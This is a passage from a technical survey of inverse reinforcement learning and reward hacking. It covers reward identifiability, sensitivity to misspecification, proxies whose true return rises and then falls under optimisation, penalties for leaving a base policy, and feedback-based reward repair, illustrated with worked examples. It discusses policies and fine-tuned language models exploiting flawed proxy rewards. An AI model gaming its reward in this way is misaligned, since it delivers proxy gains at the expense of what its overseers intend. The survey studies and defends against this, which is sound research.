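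γ · E_p[Φ(S′)] − Φ(s) = γ̃ · E_q[Ψ(S′)] − Ψ(s) for every state and action,

because adding this term to the reward would then be undetectable in both environments.

In the original two-state example, every shaping term has the form (0, 0.5k, −k, −0.5k), up to a constant. In the new environment, where action 1 in state 0 no longer works, both actions in that state have the same result, so a shaping term must give them equal values. A term can therefore be a shaping term in both environments only if k is 0, so the two environments together determine the reward up to a constant.

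A second discount factor also works. The rewards (0, 3, 2, 2) and (0, 5, −2, 0) predict the same behaviour at γ = 0.5. At γ = 0.9, a Boltzmann-rational expert with β = 1 stays in state 1 about 38% of the time under the first reward and 21% under the second. Such data is harder to find in practice, because a researcher cannot change a person's discount factor, and two people with different discount factors may also want different things.

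*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) considers several experts who share a reward but act under different conditions. With two experts, one can check from the transition matrices whether their behaviour determines the reward up to a constant. The equation for Φ and Ψ is a system of |S||A| linear equations in 2|S| unknowns. Matching constant potentials always solve it, so its rank is at most 2|S| − 1, and the reward is determined up to a constant exactly when the rank reaches this maximum.

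A learner needs more environments when the reward depends on the next state. If an action succeeds with probability 0.8 in one environment and 0.5 in another, knowing its average reward in each is enough to calculate its rewards for success and failure. For an action with ten possible results, the learner needs at least ten environments in which the probability distributions over those results are linearly independent.

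In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017), the learner acts while it learns, proposing a policy for each of a sequence of tasks on behalf of the same person. If a policy is worse than what the person would have done, the person is surprised and demonstrates the desired behaviour. The aim is to keep the number of surprises low. The learner doesn't have to resolve an ambiguity in the reward until it leads to a bad policy, but it then learns from a mistake, so the approach suits tasks where mistakes do little harm or the person can check a policy before anyone uses it.

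### Learning an opponent's reward

In games, the other players' behaviour is part of each player's environment. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi, 2026) studies a leader who commits to a policy and a follower who responds to it, such as rangers and a poacher. The rangers can choose a good patrol policy without knowing the poacher's exact reward, as long as the reward they learn predicts his responses well enough. The paper calls this strategic identifiability.

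For example, suppose a poacher can hunt in the north or the south, and the south is always worth 0 to him. One reward gives him 4 in the north if it is unguarded and −2 if it is guarded. Another gives him 1 in the north either way. If the rangers guard the north half the time, going north is worth 1 on average under both rewards, so under a standard model of noisy choice he goes there 73% of the time in both cases. If the rangers always guarded the north, he would go there 12% of the time under the first reward and still 73% under the second. We cannot learn from more data on the half-time patrol whether always guarding the north would deter him.

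Bergerault and colleagues prove that in some games, no algorithm that keeps the leader's policy fixed can bring the leader's loss below a certain positive level with probability greater than 1/2, however many observations it makes. Their algorithm therefore varies the leader's policy to obtain informative responses from the follower. After K interactions, its loss is at most proportional to d/√K, apart from logarithmic factors, where d is the number of features in the follower's reward. They also prove that in the worst case the loss of any algorithm is at least proportional to √(d/K). Halving the loss thus takes about four times as many interactions under either bound, but the bounds differ by a factor of √d, again apart from logarithmic factors.

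The algorithm relies on the follower responding to the leader's current policy as the model assumes. For example, a poacher who realised that the rangers were testing him could respond misleadingly.

### Which errors about the demonstrator are harmless

Even with enough environments, a learner needs a model of how the demonstrator's reward leads to behaviour. People don't fit the usual models exactly, and researchers can detect differences between human data and data these models generate. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate study how wrong a model can be before the learned reward becomes wrong in a way that matters.

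Let g be the function that turns the demonstrator's true reward R into a policy, and f the function the learner assumes. With unlimited data, the learner finds a reward R′ such that f(R′) = g(R). The error in f is harmless if R′ always has the same optimal policies as R or, by a stricter standard, always orders policies the same way. Skalse and Abate assume that the learner never sees a policy that is impossible under its own model.

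| Assumed demonstrator | Errors that preserve the optimal policies | Errors that preserve the policy ordering |
|---|---|---|
| optimal | none | none; the ordering is uncertain even if the model is right |
| Boltzmann-rational | any, if the demonstrator takes every action sometimes and the optimal ones most often | a wrong β |
| maximum-entropy | a wrong weight on the bonus, and others that are hard to describe simply | a wrong weight on the bonus |

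A wrong β only rescales the inferred losses from mistakes. In the two-state example, the losses from staying in states 0 and 1 keep their ratio of 8 to 1, so the ordering is still right.

Suppose the demonstrator picks the better action 70% of the time in both states, regardless of how much better it is. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality with β = 1 infers a penalty of about 0.85 for staying in either state. It still finds the right optimal policy, π10, but ranks π00 above π01, which reverses their true order.

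Confusing the two standard models of noisy experts also changes the ordering. If the learner in the two-state example assumes that a maximum-entropy expert is Boltzmann-rational, it infers a cost ratio of about 20 to 1 instead of 8 to 1. In other environments, the learner can even infer the wrong optimal policy, because a maximum-entropy expert may often choose a worse action that lets it act more randomly later.

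### Wrong discount factors and transition probabilities

Under each of the three standard models of the demonstrator, assuming a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities means that, for at least some true rewards, the learned reward will not have exactly the right optimal policies. The only exception is that a wrong discount factor does no harm in an environment where actions never affect the next state. This matters because estimates of how strongly people discount the future vary widely. Skalse and Abate at first presumed that nearly correct parameters would still lead to nearly correct rewards.

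In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate use a STARC distance to measure how far a learned reward is from the true one. They prove that with any error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities, however small, no bound below 0.5 on this distance can be guaranteed.

The proof for the discount factor has two cases. In the first, the demonstrator's discount factor differs from the one we use to measure distance. Let S be a shaping term for the demonstrator's discount factor that does not give all policies the same value at ours. The demonstrator behaves identically under the rewards S and −S, so the learner returns the same reward for both. But S and −S order the policies in opposite ways at our discount factor, so they are at distance 1. By the triangle inequality, the learned reward is at least 0.5 from one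 of them. In the second case, the demonstrator's discount factor equals ours, so the learner must be assuming a different one. A shaping term for the learner's discount factor then gives two opposite rewards that the learner could not distinguish even if its model were right.

The size of the error depends on the true reward. In the two-state example, suppose the expert is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1 and γ = 0.9, while the learner assumes γ = 0.5 and the distance is also computed with γ = 0.5. If the true reward is (0, 3, 2, 2), the learner infers that staying is worse than moving by 2.53 in the first state and 0.47 in the second, and its reward is only 0.03 from the true one. An expert with the reward (−1.2, −9, 12.8, 2) would behave identically, because this is the first reward shaped for γ = 0.9. The learner would therefore infer the same reward as before, but it would be 0.79 from the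 true one. The theorem rules out a guarantee that covers all rewards, but a large mistake about γ may do little damage for a particular reward.

For transition probabilities, Skalse and Abate use redistribution instead of shaping. They describe a grid with a firm version and a slippery version. On firm ground, each move goes straight ahead. On slippery ground, it goes straight ahead or along either of the neighbouring diagonals, with equal probability. Suppose one reward gives 3 for a step straight right and 0 for each diagonal to the right, while another gives −3 for a step straight right and 3 for each of those diagonals. Steps to the left earn the negatives of these values, and steps straight up or down earn nothing. Choosing "right" on slippery ground earns an average of 1 under both rewards, but on firm ground it earns 3 under the first and −3 under the second. A learner that observes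 someone on slippery ground but assumes firm ground cannot tell which of the two rewards the person has.

Small errors in the observed policy can also be serious, because a demonstrator who hardly cares about the outcome behaves almost randomly, whichever outcome they prefer. If the two-state reward is 0.001 times the true one and β = 1, the expert stays in state 0 with probability 49.93%, compared with 50.10% for the negative of that reward. Distinguishing the two rewards with a 5% error rate either way takes nearly a million observed choices in state 0. Excluding small rewards does not solve the problem, because shaping can make the numbers in a reward large without strengthening any preference between policies.

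More knowledge about the reward can remove some of these counterexamples. For instance, if only one transition has a non-zero reward, a wrong discount factor does not affect which policies are optimal. If the learner chooses from a known set of rewards, such as those that are zero almost everywhere, and the true reward very probably belongs to that set, robustness on the set is enough for a good result with high probability.

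Worst-case theorems don't imply that learning a reward from demonstrations usually fails. Rawat and Rust report that Google Maps fitted route preferences to 110 million trips and improved route quality, by its own measure, by 16 to 24%. A route recommender can be useful even if its reward doesn't rank every possible policy correctly.

### Separating a person's reward from their biases

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018), which Skalse and Abate cite, shows that a learner cannot infer both the demonstrator's biases and the reward from behaviour and a preference for simple explanations alone. Learning the biases from the same data as the reward is therefore not enough to avoid wrong assumptions about the demonstrator.

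The two-state example shows the difficulty. An expert who always switches states could have any of these combinations of reward and decision rule:

- the true reward, and a rule that maximises return;
- the negative of the true reward, and a rule that minimises return;
- a reward of zero, and a habit of switching.

The same behaviour is predicted whether the expert maximises a reward, minimises the negative of that reward, or acts out of habit. Someone who wanted to help the expert would draw opposite conclusions from the first two explanations. More demonstrations can't distinguish those two, even in other environments, because minimising the negative of a reward always leads to the same choices as maximising the reward. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't reliably identify the right one either, because reversing both the goal and the sign of the reward makes the description hardly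 any longer, and habit may be the simplest explanation of all.

This is a more basic problem than the ambiguity that shaping causes, because the data can fit both a reward and its exact opposite.

The impossibility depends on having no information about the demonstrator except their behaviour, and modest assumptions can supply the missing information. If we assume that the demonstrator takes every action sometimes and the optimal ones most often, we exclude the rule that minimises return. Skalse and Abate's result on Boltzmann rationality implies that the learner can then recover the right optimal policies without knowing the exact pattern of mistakes, provided that the discount factor and transition probabilities are correct. The assumption fails for someone who usually gives in to a temptation they would rather resist, because they choose the worse action most often. The learner would then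 mistake the temptation for the goal.

Other kinds of data can help with such cases. A person who gives in to temptation may still say, when asked, that the other outcome is better. In the two-state example, if the person honestly answers that moving from state 0 to state 1 is better than staying in state 0, that one answer rules out the negative of the true reward. Answers can also contain errors, but not necessarily the same ones as actions. Skalse and Abate likewise suggest combining demonstrations with other sources of data, and examining a learned reward carefully before relying on it.

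## How much true return an imperfect proxy can lose

A single inversion, however small or unlikely, makes a pair of rewards hackable. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is "arguably too strict" and regard it as a starting point for further theory. They sketch two ways to relax it, and later work has quantified how much true return an imperfect proxy can lose.

### Tolerances and probabilities

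The first relaxation counts an inversion only if the true values of the two policies differ by more than a tolerance ε. In the two-state example, where the true reward is (0, 3, 2, 2), the proxy (0, 3, 2, 1.999) is acceptable if ε is at least 0.0015. For the proxy (0, 3, 2, 1), ε must be at least 1.5, which is 37.5% of the range of true values.

This version ignores how much the proxy gains. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, which concerns wrong transition probabilities, uses a tolerance that requires both the gain and the loss to exceed ε. If we apply that condition to rewards, (0, 3, 2, 1) needs a tolerance of only 0.75. The two rewards differ by 1 for staying in state 1 and agree on everything else, and the visit count for staying there lies between 0 and 1.5. The proxy gain and true loss of any move therefore add up to at most 1.5, so they cannot both exceed 0.75. A run can still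 lose the full 1.5 by drifting between policies of equal proxy value, but if it has gained 0.75 on the proxy since leaving a policy, it can have lost at most 0.75.

The second relaxation counts inversions or weights them by how likely training is to encounter them, so the result depends on our assumptions about training. Among the six pairs of deterministic policies, the proxy (0, 3, 2, 1) reverses none and the proxy (0, 3, 2, 3) reverses one. Yet over all stochastic policies, the first proxy allows a slightly larger loss than the second.

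### Why true return rises and then falls

Karwowski and colleagues assume steepest ascent, a search that always changes the visit counts in the direction that raises the proxy value fastest. They expect most training methods to follow a roughly similar path. Inside the polytope of visit counts, this is the direction of the proxy itself, so true value also rises if the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90°.

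The path eventually reaches the boundary, because visit counts cannot be negative. It then follows the boundary in the direction that raises the proxy fastest, and this may lower the true value.

The proxy (0, 3, 2, 3) shows both stages. The search starts from the policy that picks both actions with equal probability.

| Point on the path | Visit counts | Proxy value | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
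| random policy | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 4 | 3.5 |
| first contact with the boundary | (0, 0.75, 0.5, 0.75) | 5.5 | 4.75 |
| π11, the proxy's optimum | (0, 0.5, 0, 1.5) | 6 | 4.5 |

Staying in state 0 is a mistake under both rewards, and on the first stretch the system stops doing it. After that, it can raise the proxy value only by staying in state 1 more often, which lowers the true value by 0.25. With the proxy (0, 3, 2, 1), the path from the same start meets the same edge but turns the other way, towards π10. The true value then rises to 5, although this pair of rewards is also hackable.

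True value can fall along a boundary only if the angle between the proxy and the true reward is larger than the angle between the proxy and the perpendicular to the boundary. In the table, these angles are about 20° and 13°. A more accurate proxy is therefore less likely to cause a fall. Karwowski and colleagues also prove that the proxy gain per unit of distance never increases along steepest ascent. In the example, it drops from 2.45 to 0.53. The proxy's direction therefore gets closer to the perpendicular as the path goes on, which explains why true value tends to fall late in optimisation.

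They measured how often true value rises and then falls as optimisation gets stronger, using grid worlds, random environments and tree-shaped environments with up to several hundred states. In each, they drew two random rewards, used one as the true reward, and built ten proxies on the line between the two. They varied the strength of optimisation by changing a bonus for randomness or, in a second version, the expert's error rate in the Boltzmann model. True value rose and then fell in 19.3% of about 30,400 cases.

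This percentage counts falls of any size. It also depends on how the researchers chose their rewards, and nobody knows whether proxies that people write resemble points between two random rewards. The finding shows that hacking in this sense is common even when no adversary picks the proxy, and that four out of five hackable proxies in such a sample caused no such fall.

### A stopping rule based on the angle

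If a designer knows that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ, the same geometry gives a rule for when to stop. Let ℓ be the length of the proxy's minimal canonical form, the part of the reward parallel to the polytope. Training should stop before the first step for which

proxy gain / distance between the visit counts < ℓ · sin θ.

If a step makes an angle φ with the proxy's direction, the left side equals ℓ · cos φ. The true reward may point up to θ further away, so its angle with the step can be as large as φ + θ. True value falls when that angle exceeds 90°, and φ + θ > 90° is equivalent to cos φ < sin θ. The rule therefore stops exactly when the step would lower value under some reward that the designer still considers possible.

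For the proxy (0, 3, 2, 3), ℓ is 2.45, and with θ = 20° the threshold is 0.84. The gain per unit of distance along the edge is 0.53, which is below the threshold, so training stops at the edge with a true value of 4.75, compared with 4.5 at the proxy's optimum. If the designer wrongly believed that the angle was at most 10°, the threshold would be 0.43, and training would continue to π11 and incur the full drop in true value.

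Overestimating θ can also reduce the true return. For the proxy (0, 3, 2, 1), the gain per unit of distance along the edge is 1.07. With the correct angle of 22°, the threshold is 0.83, so training continues to the best policy. If the designer knew only that the angle was at most 30°, the threshold would be 1.10 and training would stop at a true return of 4.875 instead of 5.

Karwowski and colleagues prove that, on any path where the proxy gain per unit of distance keeps falling, this stopping point has the highest worst-case true value. They also bound the loss relative to the true optimum, but the bound is loose. For (0, 3, 2, 3), it is about 3.6 out of a range of 4, while the actual loss at the stopping point is 0.25.

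In the researchers' experiments, the rule prevented every fall in true return. The table shows the share of true reward lost by using the rule when they controlled optimisation through the bonus for randomness. Results for the Boltzmann version were similar.

| Environment | Average loss | Median loss | Largest gain from stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| grid with a cliff | 44% | 44% | 14% |
| grid with a rewarded path | 41% | 36% | 62% |
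| grid with rewards at the end | 29% | 21% | 21% |
| tree | 20% | 10% | 49% |
| random transitions | 10% | 0.1% | 43% |

The averages are high because the rule guards against every possible true reward within the angle, while most of those rewards would have kept rising. Among the cases where the true reward does fall, a straight-line fit to the data puts the break-even point at a fall of about a fifth of the range of true values. Below that point, the fall loses less true return, on average, than the rule that prevents it. Individual cases scatter widely around the line. Karwowski and colleagues conclude that the rule suits situations where avoiding a fall is essential.

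Using it also requires a bound on the angle θ. They suggest estimating the angle from expert judgements of true reward, or from the learning method and the amount of data behind the proxy. Visit counts are also hard to obtain in large environments, where a team would have to estimate them from simulated runs.

### Judging a proxy against a reference policy

Laidlaw and colleagues' second objection is that the definition of hackability treats a sensible but imperfect proxy the same as the negative of the true reward, since both form a hackable pair with the true reward. Optimising the negative is obviously harmful, but nobody would call it a proxy. They want a definition that recognises reasonable proxies and sets a level of true reward below which the result counts as hacking.

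A base policy supplies both. It might be a typical human driver, the existing treatment for a disease, or a language model before reinforcement learning. A proxy is *r*-correlated if its correlation with the true reward is r > 0 over the states and actions that the base policy visits, weighted by visit counts. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy has a lower true value than the base policy. The proxy is hackable if at least one of its optimal policies has a lower true value than the base policy.

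Their traffic simulation illustrates the idea. A few automated cars share a road with human drivers, the true reward penalises total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. Under ordinary driving, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. Cars optimised for the proxy instead block the on-ramp, so motorway traffic flows freely while the cars on the ramp never get in. Human drivers rarely do this, so the correlation under ordinary driving doesn't reflect it.

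In the two-state example, the verdict on the proxy (0, 3, 2, 3) depends on the base policy:

| Base policy | Its true value | Correlation | True value of π11 | Hackable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| each action with probability 1/2 | 3.5 | 0.94 | 4.5 | no |
| switches states 90% of the time | 4.7 | 0.96 | 4.5 | yes |

The correlation is slightly higher in the second row, but a good base policy is harder to beat. In the first row, true value falls from 4.75 to 4.5 on the way to π11. Karwowski and colleagues would record this as a fall, but the definition allows it because the policy never drops below its starting point.

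### A guaranteed minimum

The correlation gives a lower bound on the change in true value. For this calculation, multiply all values and visit counts by 1 − γ, so that the counts add up to 1 and J is an average reward per step. Let J₁ be true value, J₂ proxy value, and σ₁ and σ₂ the standard deviations of the two rewards under the base policy. For any policy π that takes no action in any state where the base policy never takes it,

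[J₁(π) − J₁(base)] / σ₁ ≥ (1/r) · ( [J₂(π) − J₂(base)] / σ₂ − √((1 − r²) · χ²) ).

The chi-squared divergence χ² measures how far π's visit counts m lie from those of the base policy:

χ² = Σ m(s, a)² / m_base(s, a) − 1.

It is zero if the two policies have the same visit counts and becomes very large if π often does something that the base policy rarely does.

The derivation of the bound starts by shifting and rescaling both rewards so that each has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base policy. Subtracting r times the true reward from the proxy leaves an error with mean 0 and variance 1 − r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a change of policy can raise the average error by at most the error's standard deviation times √χ². Any proxy gain beyond that amount must come from the true reward.

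For π11 and the random base policy, χ² is 1.5. Converted back to ordinary values, the bound guarantees a gain of at least 0.90, and the actual gain is 1. With the better base policy, χ² is about 10.4 because π11 mostly stays in state 1 and that base policy rarely does. The bound then permits a fall of up to 0.203, and the actual fall is 0.2. The bound is much tighter here than the general bounds from EPIC and STARC distances because it compares two particular policies.

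The bound suggests what to optimise instead of the raw proxy:

J₂(π) − λ√χ², with λ = σ₂√(1 − r²).

A designer who maximises this exactly cannot do worse than the base policy, because the base policy scores J₂(base) with no penalty. That rules out hacking but doesn't guarantee an improvement, since the best choice may be to keep the base policy. The weight λ also depends on r, which the designer can estimate only with some information about true reward.

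### When a small average error hides a large loss

Correlation, like average error, gives little weight to whatever is rare in the data. Suppose the base policy in the two-state example switches states 99% of the time, and a reward learned from its behaviour is (3, 3, 2, 2). Its only mistake is to give staying in state 0 a reward of 3 instead of 0. That action makes up 0.5% of the data, so the average absolute error is only 0.015, and the correlation with the true reward is 0.92. But the optimal policy under the learned reward is π00, the worst policy under the true reward, so optimising the learned reward lowers true value from 4.97 to 1.

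*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* by Fluri and colleagues (2024) studies this problem, the error-regret mismatch. The example shows why no fixed level of average error is safe for every dataset. If the base policy switched 99.9% of the time, the same learned reward would have an average error of only 0.0015, but its optimal policy would be just as bad.

For one fixed dataset that covers every action, a low enough average error guarantees a small loss. An action that makes up 0.5% of the data can have an error of at most 200 times the average. By the reasoning behind the STARC bound, errors of at most e per reward reduce the optimiser's true return by at most 4e in this environment, so the loss is at most 800 times the average error. To guarantee a loss below 1% of the range of true values, the average error would have to be under 0.00005. In a large environment, some actions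 are much rarer than 0.5%, so the average error would have to be correspondingly smaller.

A penalty for leaving the base policy can prevent the damage in the example. For any penalty weight λ above 0.034, the best policy under the penalised proxy is the base policy, and the recommended λ is 0.20. But the penalty doesn't correct the learned reward, and here it brings no improvement over the base policy.

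Language-model fine-tuning usually uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence instead, which compares action probabilities. In the example, a weight of 0.073 on this divergence is enough to make π00 score worse than the base policy. If the base policy instead switches 99.99% of the time and the learned reward for staying in state 0 is 300, the average error is still 0.015, but the necessary weight is over 32. As an action becomes rarer, the KL divergence grows with the logarithm of its rarity, while the error possible at the same average grows in direct proportion. No single KL weight can therefore protect against every reward with a given average error. A designer who has grounds for limiting the size of learned rewards could exclude the second case.

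### Penalties on actions and on visit counts

An action penalty has another weakness when decisions have lasting effects. A policy with a 1% chance of taking an irreversible step at each moment has a 63% chance of having taken it after 100 moments. Its action probabilities can stay close to a cautious policy's while it ends up in quite different states. Laidlaw and colleagues found such a case in a simulator of diabetes patients, where the proxy puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that usually gave only slightly less insulin than the base policy drove blood glucose far outside the healthy range. They also prove that, in general, almost no penalty on action probabilities can guarantee a minimum change in true reward.

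To penalise visit counts directly, they trained a second neural network to tell the states and actions of the new policy from those of the base policy. They used its output to estimate the ratio of the two policies' visit counts, then calculated the penalty from that ratio. They tested penalties on actions and on visit counts, each with KL and chi-squared divergence, and trained five policies for every setting. The table gives the median true reward of the best version of each kind.

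| Environment | Base policy | Proxy without penalty | Best action penalty | Best visit-count penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −10.24 | −2.65 |
| blood glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| watering tomatoes on a grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

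Without a penalty, optimising the proxy led to a much lower true reward than the base policy in all four environments. Action penalties prevented the collapse but brought almost no improvement in the pandemic and glucose simulations. The best visit-count penalty beat the base policy in every environment. On the grid it also beat training on the true reward, so the true-reward column is not an upper limit.

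The table somewhat overstates how well every method would do in practice, because it uses the best penalty strength for each, and a designer without the true reward could not choose it this way. Results also vary among visit-count penalties. In traffic, a chi-squared penalty that counted only states, not actions, reached −2.18, barely better than the base policy and well short of the action penalties. Laidlaw and colleagues report that chi-squared and visit-count penalties worked over a wider range of strengths, which makes a poor choice less harmful.

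Laidlaw and colleagues also fine-tuned a language model to maximise the score of a small reward model, with a larger reward model standing in for the true reward. When a model gives a single answer to each prompt, penalties on actions and on visit counts are the same, so this test compares only the KL and chi-squared divergences. The true reward was 16.37 for the base model and 9.16 after optimisation without a penalty. It was 16.81 with the usual KL penalty and 16.94 with the chi-squared penalty. This difference is smaller than the spread between KL runs (a standard deviation of 0.27), so it is weak evidence for replacing KL. The larger reward model is itself a proxy, and they found that it could also be hacked with enough optimisation. They expect the choice between actions and visit counts to matter for language models that hold long conversations or use tools, where one output affects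 what the model sees next.

### Repairing the proxy with feedback

Penalties keep a policy near the base policy, which is of limited use if the base policy is poor. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, instead correct the proxy where optimisation exposes its errors. Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair, repeats four steps:

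1. Train a policy on the current reward.
2. Ask people to compare its trajectories with those of a reference policy.
3. Fit a correction g, which depends on the state, the action and the next state, to all comparisons so far.
4. Add g to the original proxy and start again.

Many corrections to a proxy reward can explain why people prefer one trajectory to another, such as raising the reward of the better trajectory or lowering that of the worse one. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues favour lowering the worse one's reward because they assume that harmful proxies usually reward something too highly. Their training objective penalises corrections to the better trajectory's reward if the original proxy ranked the pair wrongly, and corrections to both rewards if it ranked the pair correctly. These penalties fade over time in case the assumption is wrong.

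If the learned reward were (3, 3, 2, 2), the method would first train π00 and compare it with a reference policy, such as the one that switches 99% of the time. People would prefer the reference policy, and the correction would mainly lower the reward for staying in state 0. Once that reward fell below 8/3, π10 would become optimal. The comparison provides the data that the original dataset lacked because it includes both a policy that exploits the error and one that doesn't.

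Their main guarantee is that once training on the repaired reward returns the same policy twice in a row, that policy is at least as good as the reference policy under the true reward. The theorem assumes that people judge trajectories by regret, here the total loss from all the suboptimal actions in a trajectory, and that they make no mistakes. It also assumes that the data include every possible pair of trajectories from the two policies and that the repaired reward agrees with every comparison. Under the repaired reward, the optimised policy has zero regret on all its trajectories, so this reward never ranks a reference trajectory above any of them. Since the repaired reward agrees with people's comparisons, people never rank a reference trajectory higher either. The optimised policy's average true regret is therefore no higher than the reference policy's, so its true value is no lower.

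The repaired and true rewards are therefore unhackable on the set containing only these two policies, and the repaired reward is also unhackable in the sense of Laidlaw and colleagues, with the reference policy as the base. Neither statement covers any other policy that training might visit. Suppose the correction lowers the reward for staying in state 0 only as far as 2.6. The repaired reward (2.6, 3, 2, 2) correctly ranks π10 above the reference policy. But it gives π00 a value of 4.9, which is 0.1 below the maximum, although π00 is still the worst policy under the true reward.

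Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also bound the total regret that accumulates while the method learns. The bound assumes that returns are linear in known features and that the method sometimes replaces its usual comparison, between the optimised policy and the reference policy, with a different pair of policies chosen for how much they would reveal. The version in their experiments always makes the usual comparison, so the bound doesn't apply to it.

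The experiments used the four environments in the table above and simulated people's answers from the true reward, with random errors. After two rounds of repair, the method had a higher true return than every alternative in three environments and matched the best alternative in the traffic environment. The alternatives included the penalties of Laidlaw and colleagues and learning a reward from scratch. Repair also beat the reference policy in all four environments, and it still matched or outperformed the alternatives when the reference policy was random. Simulated answers are a favourable test, since real people may misjudge a long trajectory in ways that random errors do not capture.

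The researchers then optimised the repaired rewards for longer than they had during the repair. True return stayed the same or improved in the traffic and pandemic simulations but eventually fell in the glucose simulation.
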